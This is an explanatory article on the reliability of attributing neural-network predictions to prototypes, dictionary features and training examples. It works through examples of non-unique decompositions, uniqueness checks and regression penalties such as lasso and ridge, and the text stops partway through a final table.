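# Reliability of contribution attributions to prototypes, features and training examples in neural networks

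## What it means to credit a prediction to prototypes, features or training examples

A contribution attribution splits a single prediction of a neural network into amounts and credits each amount to a part of the network or its training data. For example, when a bird classifier gives a photograph a high score for "red-bellied woodpecker", an attribution might credit most of that score to a stored image patch of a woodpecker's head and the rest to a patch of its wing. Developers use these attributions to debug models, and researchers use them to work out how networks compute.

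A *unit* is anything that can receive credit for a prediction, such as a stored patch, a neuron, a learned feature or a training example. A unit's *contribution* is the amount of the prediction credited to it. A *decomposition* is a set of contributions, or of weights on units, that together reproduce a prediction or an internal representation.

### From an input to a sum

Many classifiers and language models share the same last steps. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the *latent vector*. For each class (or possible next word), a final linear layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight, then sums the products and a constant called the bias. The result is a *logit*, the score for that class before another function turns all the scores into probabilities. For a latent vector h, class weights w and bias b, the logit is w · h + b.

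Linearity makes it possible to split a logit into contributions. If the latent vector h is a weighted combination of some units, the logit is the same weighted combination of the units' scores, plus the bias. Suppose h = (2, 1), w = (1, 2) and b = 0.5, so the logit is 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, and there are three units, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Their scores w · A, w · B and w · C are 1, 2 and 3. The latent vector equals 2A + B, which gives A and B contributions of 2 each. It also equals A + C and 2C − B.

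| Decomposition of (2, 1) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice A plus B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| A plus C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Twice C minus B | 0 | −2 | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Unit B supports the class in the first row, contributes nothing in the second and counts against the class in the third. In all three rows, the contributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, which here is the bias. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls such attributions *complete*.

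### Three families of units

A *prototype* is a stored latent vector, often that of a patch of a training image, to which a network compares new inputs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind. In its example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one prototype of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. The last layer multiplies every similarity by a weight for the class and adds the products, with no bias, so each product is the contribution of one prototype. Because the network itself computes these similarities, a trained ProtoPNet determines how the class score for a given image is divided among the prototypes. An analyst who instead rebuilds a latent vector from prototypes afterwards faces the choice in the table above.

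Neurons and dictionary features are directions inside the network. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, which scales a fixed direction that the neuron adds to the latent vector. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the neuron's direct contribution to a word's logit is therefore its activation times the dot product of that direction and the word's weights in the last layer (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys one proposed explanation, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions and so let the features' directions overlap. Researchers therefore also learn a *dictionary*, a large set of directions, a few of which are enough to approximate each latent vector. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder,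 and its mostly zero list of activations is called a *sparse code*. Some models have such units built in. Steerling-8B, a language model trained to route its predictions through named concepts, computes each logit as a sum of concept contributions plus a residual that no concept accounts for (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

Training examples can receive credit in two quite different ways. SimplEx, a method by Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, approximates the latent vector of a new input as a mixture of the latent vectors of chosen examples, with weights between zero and one that sum to one. The linear last layer carries those weights over to the logit. (The representer theorem gives a related sum over the training set under restrictive assumptions.)

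The alternative begins with removal. The *leave-one-out effect* of an example is the change in the prediction after someone deletes the example from the training set and trains again. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the main relatives of this idea:

- influence functions approximate the effect with derivatives and avoid retraining;
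- Data Shapley averages the effect of adding an example over all subsets of the other examples;
- datamodels fit a linear function from the presence or absence of each example to the output.

These scores answer a useful question, but, as Crabbé and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to rebuild a prediction from them.

### Composition and counterfactual effect

"Contribution" thus covers two questions: which terms add up to the logit for a given input in a trained network, and what the logit would have been without the unit. The second question is counterfactual. Removing a neuron or feature means setting its activation to zero or another replacement value and rerunning the rest of the network. To remove a training example, the network has to be retrained without it, which can change every weight.

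The two answers coincide in one important case. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) compares three ways of scoring a unit: adding it alone to an empty baseline, deleting it from the full set, and multiplying its activation by the derivative of the output. It proves that all three give the same number when the latent vector is a linear function of the units and the last layer is also linear. In the first row of the table, deleting A lowers the logit by 2, which is exactly A's contribution. In the second row, deleting A lowers it by only 1. Agreement among the three scores within a decomposition doesn't help in choosing which decomposition to use.

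A unit's contribution can be read as the effect of removing it only if the rest of the network's computation stays the same. When the unit sits earlier in the network, later layers use its output, so removing it can change what they compute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that call for a fact. For each layer, they computed its direct contribution to the logit of the most likely next word, and then how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though removal also deprives later layers of their input. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its own contribution and made up for part of the loss.

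Ahmad and colleagues dispute that other parts of a network start compensating when a neuron is removed. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and gradually varied the signal in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. On their account, 52 of those already oppose the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal only removes that opposition. The evidence comes mainly from a single task and from directions they selected for their readable vocabulary, so it may not settle the question for language models in general. On either account, a neuron's term in the sum can differ widely from the effect of removing the neuron, and both numbers can be correct.

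### Three requirements

Whether an attribution is reliable depends on three requirements, and each needs its own test.

The attribution should be *uniquely defined*, meaning that exactly one set of contributions fits the given network, input, units and stated rules. The technical term is *identifiable*, which means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the quantity, up to harmless changes such as reordering the units.

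An attribution should *recur*, meaning that repeating the procedure with a different random seed or data order should give the same credits, within a stated tolerance. The repetition may involve only the attribution step, such as fitting a new dictionary to the same network, or may also include retraining the network.

An attribution should also *predict the effects of interventions*. Madsen and colleagues call this "agreement". To test it, one computes from the contributions alone how far an intervention should move the logit, then carries out the intervention and checks that the observed change is within a chosen tolerance of the forecast. The test must specify both the intervention and the quantity to forecast. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single dictionary features in the small language model Pythia-70M and forecast the activations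 of features one layer later. The standard forecast, which assumes that the same features stay active, had a median error of 0.739 of the true change, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Letting the set of active features change cut the error to 0.121. But this improved forecast was worse than the standard one at predicting the model's output on a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects.

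Passing one test does not imply passing another. A rule that splits every logit equally among all units is uniquely defined and gives the same attributions whenever the logit is the same, but it will rarely predict the effect of removing a unit. A method that gives exactly one answer for each trained network can still give different answers for different networks. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between reading a feature's value from a latent vector, identifying its direction, and showing by intervention that the network uses it.

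### Why an exact sum is not enough

An attribution can be wrong even if its contributions sum exactly to the prediction, because that sum is only one equation. With 100 units, 99 of the contributions can take any values, provided that the last one makes up the difference.

Rebuilding the whole latent vector is a stricter demand, because it imposes one equation per dimension. These equations would often be enough to determine the weights if there were few units, but sets of units are usually *overcomplete*, meaning they have more members than the representation has dimensions. Chen and colleagues trained their bird classifier on 200 species with 10 prototypes each, or 2,000 in total, and used latent vectors with 128, 256 or 512 channels. A later critique, *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), kept 10 prototypes per class with 128 or 256 channels. Even at 512 channels, at least 1,488 independent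 changes to the prototype weights, called null directions, leave the rebuilt vector unchanged. A dictionary of 4,096 features for 768-dimensional activations has at least 3,328 null directions. The public Pythia-70M dictionaries that Li used are far larger, with 32,768 features for 512-dimensional activations.

These counts assume that the weights can take any value, but actual methods restrict them. The Pythia-70M dictionaries allow only 16 active features at each position in a text, and SimplEx requires a mixture. Such restrictions can remove all or only some of the freedom in choosing weights. Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions spaced evenly around a plane and activations that cannot be negative. If only one feature is active, a simple decoder recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel to the zero vector, and no decoder can tell that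 input from one with no active features. Crabbé and colleagues note that a SimplEx mixture may not be unique either. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same conclusion about sparse autoencoders and warns against treating a learned dictionary as the one true set of features.

An exact sum also doesn't show that the same attribution would recur, because each repetition can pass the check with different contributions. Kůr and colleagues fitted concepts to an image classifier with four standard linear methods, in sets of 5, 25 and 50 and with three random seeds. The contributions always added up, to within rounding error, to the logit of the rebuilt latent vector, so additivity gave no reason to prefer any of these sets. That logit can also differ from the network's actual one, depending on how well the concepts rebuild the latent vector. Retraining the network adds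 further variation, and Madsen and colleagues stress that equally accurate models can yield contradictory attributions for the same input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for strongly correlated input features. No ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete in the sense of ordering every feature.

A model with one input is enough to show that a complete attribution may not predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose two functions both equal 0 at the baseline input 0 and 1 at the actual input 1. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 2 and is falling by the time the input reaches 1. A complete attribution must credit the input with exactly 1 for both functions, although a small increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022)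 proved a general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, covering every method that is complete and treats each feature separately whenever the model does, including the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such attributions cannot be relied on to do better than random guessing about how the output responds to changes near a given input.

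The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of that kind, but the same researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. It does not apply to linear models, so it does not affect the narrow question of what happens if one term in the last layer is removed and nothing else changes. Questions about earlier neurons or training examples involve nonlinear computation, so this exemption does not cover them. For questions about inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then answering it by running the model many times on changed inputs.

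## Checking whether a decomposition is unique

Of the three requirements, uniqueness is the easiest to check, because linear algebra is enough and nobody has to retrain the network or intervene on it. The check applies whenever an analyst rebuilds a latent vector from known units, whether these are prototypes, dictionary features or training examples. It has four steps:

1. Collect the latent vectors of the n units and make them the columns of a matrix U, with one row per latent dimension. If the weights have to sum to one, add a row of ones to U and a one to the target.
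2. Compute the rank of U, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns.
3. Subtract the rank from n. The difference is the number of independent null directions, and a singular value decomposition of U supplies a set of them.
4. For each unit, compute the smallest and the largest contribution that any permitted set of weights can give it.

A null direction is a nonzero list v of changes to the weights for which Uv = 0. If two different lists of weights a and b both rebuild the target, then U(a − b) = 0, so their difference is a null direction. The weights are therefore unique if there are no null directions. They may still be unique if there are some, because moving along a null direction can break another rule, for example by making a weight negative. Step 4 covers this case.

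Some units can have a definite weight even when others don't. If deleting a unit's column lowers the rank, every null direction has a zero at that unit, so the unit's weight is the same in all decompositions.

### An example with four references

Suppose a network maps each point (x, y) in a two-dimensional latent space to the output 3x + y. An analyst wants to explain the target (1, 1), whose output is 4, as a weighted average of four reference examples: A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0), C = (2, 2) and D = (0, 2). The weights can't be negative and must sum to one.

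Half A plus half C gives (1, 1), and so does half B plus half D. With the row of ones, the matrix has rank 3, so the four references have one null direction, (1, −1, 1, −1). Adding the same amount to the weights of A and C and subtracting it from those of B and D leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. In every decomposition, therefore, A and C each have weight p, and B and D each have weight ½ − p, where p can be anywhere between 0 and ½.

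| Reference | Its own output | Credit with half A, half C | Credit with a quarter each | Credit with half B, half D | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 4 | 4 | |

C can receive any share of the credit, from none to all. A's weight is ambiguous, but its contribution is always zero because its output is zero. Some comparisons also hold in every decomposition, such as B's contribution being three times D's.

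The ranges depend on the target. For (1.5, 0.5), with an output of 5, the null direction is the same, but B's contribution must lie between 3 and 4.5, and C's between 0 and 2. An analyst can safely report that B accounts for most of this output. For (1, 0), the only valid decomposition is half A plus half B, because moving either way along the null direction would push the weight of C or D below zero.

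### Computing the ranges

Larger problems require two linear programs per unit, to minimize and maximize its contribution under the equations and the sign rules. *Computationally efficient flux variability analysis* describes the same procedure, which biologists have long used to find how much the rate of each reaction in a metabolic network can vary. Because the permitted weights form a convex set, every value between a unit's minimum and maximum contribution occurs in some decomposition.

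Each range applies to one unit at a time. In the example, B and C can't both be at their maximum. To find out how much credit a group of units can receive, or whether one unit always receives more than another, the analyst should optimize the group's total or the difference between the two units' credit directly.

The width of a contribution range comes from the equations, so testing the network on more inputs will not narrow the range for this input. This makes it different from a confidence interval. *Modeling tissue-specific Drosophila metabolism identifies high sugar diet-induced metabolic dysregulation in muscle*, which applies the procedure to fruit flies, makes the same distinction for reaction rates.

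Reconstruction is rarely exact in practice, so the analyst has to choose a tolerance, much as biologists often require, say, 90% of the maximum growth rate. The singular values of U indicate how much the tolerance matters. Moving the weights a distance t along a direction with singular value σ changes the rebuilt vector by σt, so a tolerance of ε permits a move of up to ε/σ. With σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is a distance of 10, much farther than weights between zero and one can move. The weights are then ambiguous in practice, even though U has no exact null direction.

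When references are nearly dependent, a little noise in the data can change the weights a lot. Zhang, Chung and Talebpour (2026) show this for synthetic control, a method from economics that also relies on weighted averages, in *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy*. A report on uniqueness should therefore give the small singular values and the tolerance along with the rank.

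### When every target has unique weights

SimplEx solves the same problem as the four-point example, but with latent vectors from a real network. Crabbé and colleagues call the set of references a *corpus*. The corpus's *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages of the references, which in the example is the square with corners A, B, C and D.

They give a condition that makes the weights unique for every target in the hull. The latent vectors h₁, …, h_C of the corpus must be *affinely independent*, which means that the only numbers λ₁, …, λ_C satisfying both

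Σ λ_c = 0 and Σ λ_c h_c = 0

are all zero. In other words, the matrix with the row of ones has no null directions.

To prove uniqueness, suppose two different lists of weights, w and w′, both sum to one and rebuild the same target h. Let λ_c = w_c − w′_c. These differences sum to 1 − 1 = 0, and Σ λ_c h_c = h − h = 0. Because the two lists differ, at least one λ_c isn't zero, which contradicts affine independence.

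The condition also limits the size of the corpus. In d dimensions, the matrix with the row of ones has d + 1 rows, so it can have at most d + 1 linearly independent columns. A corpus of more than d + 1 examples therefore always fails the condition. In a plane, the limit is three examples.

A corpus that fails the check still has unique weights for some targets, such as the point (1, 0). But any target that can be rebuilt with all weights above zero has more than one decomposition, because a small enough step along a null direction keeps the weights positive. These targets form the interior of the hull. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) accordingly describes non-unique weights as typical for targets inside the hull.

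Crabbé and colleagues suggest building a suitable corpus one example at a time and rejecting any example that is an affine combination of those already in it. The price is a smaller hull, which will contain fewer targets. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the large corpus and choose a subset for each target: at most d + 1 examples whose hull contains the target and has the smallest volume. They state that the weights on this smallest hull are unique. The choice of hull may not be, however. In the four-point example, the diagonals AC and BD both contain (1, 1) and both have zero area, so the rule doesn't settle whether C receives 4 or nothing. (Penalties on the weights are another way to break such ties.)

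### Targets outside the hull

When a target lies outside the hull, no weighted average of corpus examples reproduces it exactly, so SimplEx uses the nearest point in the hull. This can make the weights unique even for a very large corpus.

The clearest result comes from synthetic control, the method that Zhang and colleagues study. Economists use it to estimate, for example, how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the state's 1988 tobacco control program. They choose a weighted average of other states that resembles California before the program. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, show that the weights are unique if the target lies outside the hull and the references are in general position, a condition that rules out coincidences such as three references on one line. Because the target is outside the hull, the nearest point in the hull lies on its boundary.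 General position ensures that each face of the boundary is a segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, with references only at its corners. These corners are affinely independent, so the proof above applies to them. In the four-point example, the nearest point to the target (1, −1) is (1, 0), which can only be decomposed as half A plus half B.

For a target outside the hull, whether the decomposition is unique depends on how the analyst measures distance. In the California data, the hull has 26,282 faces. Abadie and Shang find that the nearest point can lie on any of 226 of them if the analyst may choose only each predictor's weight, and on any of 3,839 if the distance measure may also account for combinations of predictors. An attribution for such a target should therefore name the distance measure.

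General position can also fail in neural networks. The latent vectors in SimplEx's cancer and digit models come from a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All examples for which a given neuron outputs zero lie on one flat face of the hull. If more than d examples lie on that face, they are affinely dependent, and a target whose nearest point is on the face may have many decompositions. The safest course is to compute the nearest point first and then run step 4 with that point as the target.

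### Why accurate reconstruction does not settle credit

Crabbé and colleagues used R² to measure how precisely SimplEx rebuilds latent vectors and outputs. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always guesses the average. One network predicted whether patients in an American database would die of prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients. Another recognized handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images.

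SimplEx scored close to 1 for latent vectors and outputs in both experiments, and did better than averages of the nearest neighbors. About five examples were enough to reach this precision. The results varied little over ten runs.

Both networks had 50-dimensional latent vectors, so an affinely independent corpus could have had at most 51 members. The corpus of patients had at least 49 null directions, and the corpus of digits at least 949. Some test inputs may still have had unique weights because they lay outside the hull, but high precision does not show which ones. The consistent R² over ten runs does not show this either. Each run used a newly trained network and a new random corpus, so the experiment did not test whether a given patient would keep the same weight.

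No measure of reconstruction could have revealed the ambiguity. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the error in the output is at most the distance between the true and rebuilt latent vectors, times a constant that depends on the last layer. The weights affect this bound only through the rebuilt vector, so all decompositions that produce the same vector have the same bound. They also give the same logit for every class. In synthetic control, by contrast, weights that fit the past equally well can lead to different forecasts. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap for learned dictionaries, which can reconstruct latent vectors well but recover known features poorly.

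Limiting the number of active references may not make a decomposition unique. In the four-point example, allowing only two active references reduces the infinitely many decompositions to two, but one credits C with 4 and the other with 0. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for uniqueness under sparsity, which is that every set of 2m columns should be linearly independent if at most m units are active. The example fails this condition because m is 2 and the four columns are linearly dependent.

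An algorithm can also return the same answer every time when the decomposition is not unique. SimplEx's published algorithm starts from equal weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the reconstruction error. In the four-point example, equal weights already reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, so the algorithm would stop immediately and credit C with 2 on every run, only because it started from those weights.

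The distance from the target to the hull, on the other hand, is unique. Crabbé and colleagues used this distance to pick out 100 British patients from a mixed group of 200, given a corpus of American patients, and it worked better than the other methods they tried. The ambiguity in the weights doesn't affect this use of SimplEx, but it does affect users who interpret the weights, as many seem to. In a survey of ten clinicians, six agreed that the values of the weights were important, and three disagreed.

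### Different references and different networks

Two decompositions of the same prediction can also disagree for reasons unrelated to null directions. Crabbé and colleagues describe an American and a British doctor who use the same cancer model, trained on American data. Each doctor explains the model's predictions with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country.

The model made a wrong prediction for one British patient. The American doctor's decomposition consisted of very similar patients whom the model had all classified correctly, which suggested that the prediction was sound. The most relevant patient in the British doctor's decomposition was one the model had misclassified, which was a reason to doubt the prediction. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that only the British corpus matters here, because similar patients in the two countries can have different outcomes.

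Each doctor compared the patient with a different group, so their answers could differ even if each decomposition were unique. An attribution should therefore always name its reference set. Step 4 can separately show whether the British doctor's warning is reliable. With 1,000 patients and 50 dimensions, there are at least 949 null directions. If the misclassified patient's smallest possible weight is zero, another equally accurate decomposition would have produced no warning.

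All these checks hold the network fixed. Contributions can also be ambiguous when many networks fit the training data about equally well, because each has its own latent vectors and output weights. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes research that reports the importance of an input variable as a range over all well-performing models, and the same idea applies to prototype networks. With only A, B and C as references, the weights for any target in their triangle are unique, but a retrained network could place the same inputs elsewhere in its latent space and give different contributions. Adding D creates ambiguity within a single network, so evidence in favor of that network will not remove it.

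The two kinds of ambiguity are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the same words for both. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, call a set of nearly equivalent weights a "Rashomon set", which more often means a set of models.

Ambiguity within a fixed network also occurs outside weighted averages. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network made no errors, yet incompatible accounts of how it computed XOR met the same standard of validity.

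### When the units themselves are unknown

So far, the units have been known and only their weights have been uncertain. The problem is harder if an analyst sees only the latent vectors and has to infer the units too.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, consider such a case in DINOv2, a widely used image model. They propose that its latent vectors are sums of several weighted averages. The vector for an image patch might combine a mixture of animal types, a mixture of positions and a mixture of depths. The architecture makes this plausible because each attention head in a layer outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, and the layer adds these outputs. Each head's possible outputs therefore lie in a convex hull. The *Minkowski sum* of several sets is the set of all sums that take one point from each.

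Fel and colleagues found some support for the idea. For example, ten reference points per image were enough to rebuild latent vectors about as well as a sparse autoencoder did. They call the evidence preliminary because other geometries could produce the same patterns.

If the hypothesis is right, the latent vectors alone do not determine which sets they were built from. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangle, which is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. Cutting the horizontal segment in two at any point gives three segments that still add up to the same rectangle, so the rectangle has infinitely many decompositions.

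The square from the four-point example is the sum of its bottom edge and its left edge. The target (1, 1) is then (1, 0) plus (0, 1), and with the output 3x + y, the two edges receive credits of 3 and 1. If the bottom edge moves one unit to the right and the left edge moves one unit to the left, their sum is still the same square, but the target is now (2, 0) plus (−1, 1), and the credits are 6 and −2. The exact shapes of the pieces therefore don't determine the credits, because shifting the pieces in opposite directions moves credit between them.

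Fel and colleagues' general proof is less convincing than their example. It relies on the *support function* of a convex set, which gives the largest value of u · x over the set for each direction u. Adding sets adds their support functions, so splitting a set into a sum means splitting its support function. The proof allows almost any smaller support function as one of the pieces, but the remainder must also be a support function, and often it isn't. For example, a triangle can only be a sum of smaller copies of itself and single points. The conclusion still holds in a weaker sense, since any convex set is the sum of two scaled-down copies of itself.

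Fel and colleagues suggest looking for the missing information in earlier layers and in the attention weights. This works directly for a single attention layer. The network computes each head's output separately before adding them up, so an analyst can record how much each head added instead of inferring it from the sum.

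## Using penalties and constraints to select one decomposition

An analyst who finds null directions but needs one set of contributions must add a rule for choosing among the decompositions. Most general-purpose rules come from regression, where the same problem arises whenever a model has more variables than observations. Here the units correspond to the variables and the latent dimensions to the observations.

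As before, U is the matrix whose columns are the units. Let h be the target and a the list of weights. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, discusses a formula that contains three popular rules:

minimize ½‖h − Ua‖² + λ₁ Σ|aᵢ| + ½λ₂ Σaᵢ²

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The *lasso* uses only the absolute-value penalty (λ₂ = 0), *ridge* uses only the squared penalty (λ₁ = 0), and the *elastic net* uses both.

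| Rule | What it selects | What it assumes | When the answer is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | Exact weights with the smallest sum of squares | Credit is spread over many units | Always |
| Ridge | A compromise between small error and small squares | The same, and some error is acceptable | Always, if λ₂ > 0 |
| Lasso | A compromise between small error and a small absolute sum | Few units are active | If the units are in general position |
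| Elastic net | A compromise among all three | Few groups of similar units are active | Always, if λ₂ > 0 |
| Non-negativity | Exact weights of zero or more | No unit is ever subtracted | Sometimes |
| Independent subset | Weights on units with no null directions | The other units deserve no credit | Always, once someone has chosen the subset |

All these rules leave the network unchanged. (Developers can also add penalties during training, for instance to keep prototypes diverse, to keep small groups of dictionary features nearly independent, or to shrink the last layer's weights so that the representer theorem applies.)

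### Squared weights

The minimum-norm weights are perpendicular to every null direction. Any other exact solution equals these weights plus some nonzero null direction v, so its sum of squares is larger by ‖v‖². The minimum is therefore unique. If the rows of U are linearly independent, the minimum-norm weights are a = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹h.

The ridge weights are a = (UᵀU + λ₂I)⁻¹Uᵀh, where I is the identity matrix. Adding λ₂I makes the matrix invertible even if U has null directions. As λ₂ shrinks to zero, the ridge weights approach the minimum-norm weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) also proves that gradient descent on the reconstruction error converges to the minimum-norm weights if it starts from zero with a suitable step size. An analyst who fits the weights this way may therefore select the minimum-norm solution without knowing it.

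*Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) explains the Bayesian interpretation of ridge. The ridge weights are the most probable ones if the reconstruction errors are normally distributed and each weight is drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, with the same width for every unit. A larger λ₂ means a narrower distribution of weights. Because the width is the same for every unit, the result depends on the length of each unit's vector.

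This matters more than it may seem. Take the units A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) again, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the target (1, 1), whose logit before the bias is 3. Storing C at half its length halves its score and doubles the weight it needs, so the set of possible credits stays the same. But the rules now select different ones:

| C stored as | Minimum norm: credit to A, B and C | Smallest absolute sum: credit to A, B and C |
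|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.33, 0.67, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.67, 1.33, 1 | C can receive anything from 0 to 3 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.76, 1.52, 0.73 | 1, 2, 0 |

Scaling every unit to length one removes this freedom, but that is also a choice. It would give C a minimum-norm credit of 1.5.

### Absolute values

The last column of the table shows what the lasso selects as λ₁ approaches zero. Unlike ridge, the lasso has no general closed-form solution, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) notes, so analysts solve it numerically.

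Tibshirani proves that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions rebuild the same vector and have the same sum of absolute weights, and no two solutions give the same unit weights of opposite sign. This improves on unpenalized weights, where any unit involved in a null direction can switch from positive to negative.

The solution is unique if the units are in *general position*. For the lasso, this means that no unit or its negative lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through a few of the others or their negatives, where the surface has fewer dimensions than the latent space. The stored vector (0.5, 0.5) breaks this condition because it lies on the line through A and B. If the entries of U come from a continuous distribution, general position holds with probability one. Latent vectors may not meet this assumption, since they can contain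 many exact zeros, and a prototype may be an average of other units.

Tibshirani built a case of this kind with five observations and ten variables, where the fourth variable was the average of the second and third. One algorithm gave the fourth variable a weight of 0.497, and another gave it zero. Both had found correct lasso solutions. Linear programs like those in step 4 of the uniqueness check gave the full ranges:

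- the second variable's weight lies between 0.25 and 0.87, so every solution includes it;
- the third lies between 0 and 0.62, and the fourth between 0 and 1.25, so some solutions omit one or the other, though none omits both.

General position is sufficient for a unique lasso solution, but not necessary. Schneider and Ewald (2017), in *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator*, give a necessary and sufficient condition. They also prove that the lasso may be unable to select certain variables, whatever the target. When C is stored as (0.4, 0.4), it never receives credit, even for a target that points exactly in its direction. A zero from the lasso may therefore reflect only the unit's scaling.

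The elastic net has a unique solution because it includes a squared penalty on the coefficients. As the penalty's weight, λ₂, shrinks to zero, this solution almost always approaches the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

### Weights that cannot be negative

Forbidding negative weights is sometimes enough to select one decomposition. *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (2018) summarizes a result that only one set of non-negative weights fits the target if a sufficiently sparse set produced it and all units lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin. Shi and colleagues' three evenly spaced directions fail the second condition, so an analyst can always raise all three weights together without changing the result.

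Guaranteeing a unique decomposition also limits how many units can be active. For an overcomplete set, *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that guaranteeing uniqueness for every combination of p active units requires at least 2p + 1 equations. With 512 latent dimensions, and therefore 512 equations, p can be at most 255. Staying within this limit doesn't ensure uniqueness, because the units' directions matter too.

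If the weights must also sum to one, as in SimplEx, the lasso penalty stops working. For non-negative weights, |aᵢ| = aᵢ, so

Σ|aᵢ| = Σaᵢ = 1

for every permitted list. The penalty adds the same constant, λ₁, to all of them and can't favor any.

*Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) shows that every other convex penalty has the same weakness. A penalty that favors sparse weights should be lower when one unit has all the weight than when all n units share it equally. But equal weights are the average of the n lists that each give one unit all the weight, and a convex function's value at an average is never larger than the average of its values. So a convex penalty can't be lower for every one of those lists than for equal weights.

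An alternative to the lasso is to subtract λΣaᵢ² from the loss, which rewards concentrated weights. *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) tested this penalty on ensembles, where many models vote with weights that sum to one. On one classification dataset, the lasso removed none of the 100 decision trees, while the new penalty removed 74. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.5%.

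The new penalty is not convex, so the problem can have several local minima, and the starting point can affect which one the algorithm finds. The penalty also may not break ties. In the four-point example, it favors the two diagonals equally. SimplEx's option for limiting a mixture to K examples, which penalizes only the smallest weights, has the same drawbacks.

A simpler approach is to fit the weights under the constraints alone and then drop the small ones. Li and colleagues prefer this to running the lasso without the sum rule and then rescaling the result, a method that had considerably larger estimation error in their experiments.

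### An independent subset

An analyst can also delete units until the rest have no null directions. This need not make the reconstruction worse, because a basis for the units' span can rebuild everything the full set can. (If the weights must be non-negative, the best subset may differ from one target to the next.)

However, the choice of subset can determine how the credit is divided. For the target (1, 1), keeping A and B gives 1 to A and 2 to B, while keeping A and C gives all 3 to C. Crabbé and colleagues' procedure adds examples one at a time and keeps whichever come first, so shuffling the corpus can change the attribution.

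One alternative is to choose units for their relevance to the target. *Learning the kernel matrix by predictive low-rank approximations* (Stražar and Curk, 2016) does this with a regression method that adds columns one at a time, choosing each by its correlation with the remaining error. If used for attribution, this approach could select a different subset of units for each prediction, which would make credits hard to compare across inputs.

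### Near-duplicate units

Weights can be unique and still be unstable. For example, the units (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are linearly independent, so every target in the plane has exactly one decomposition. But changing the target from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) moves all the weight from the first unit to the second.

| Rule | Weights for (1, 0) | Weights for (1, 0.1) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
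| Ridge, strength 0.01 | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.03 |
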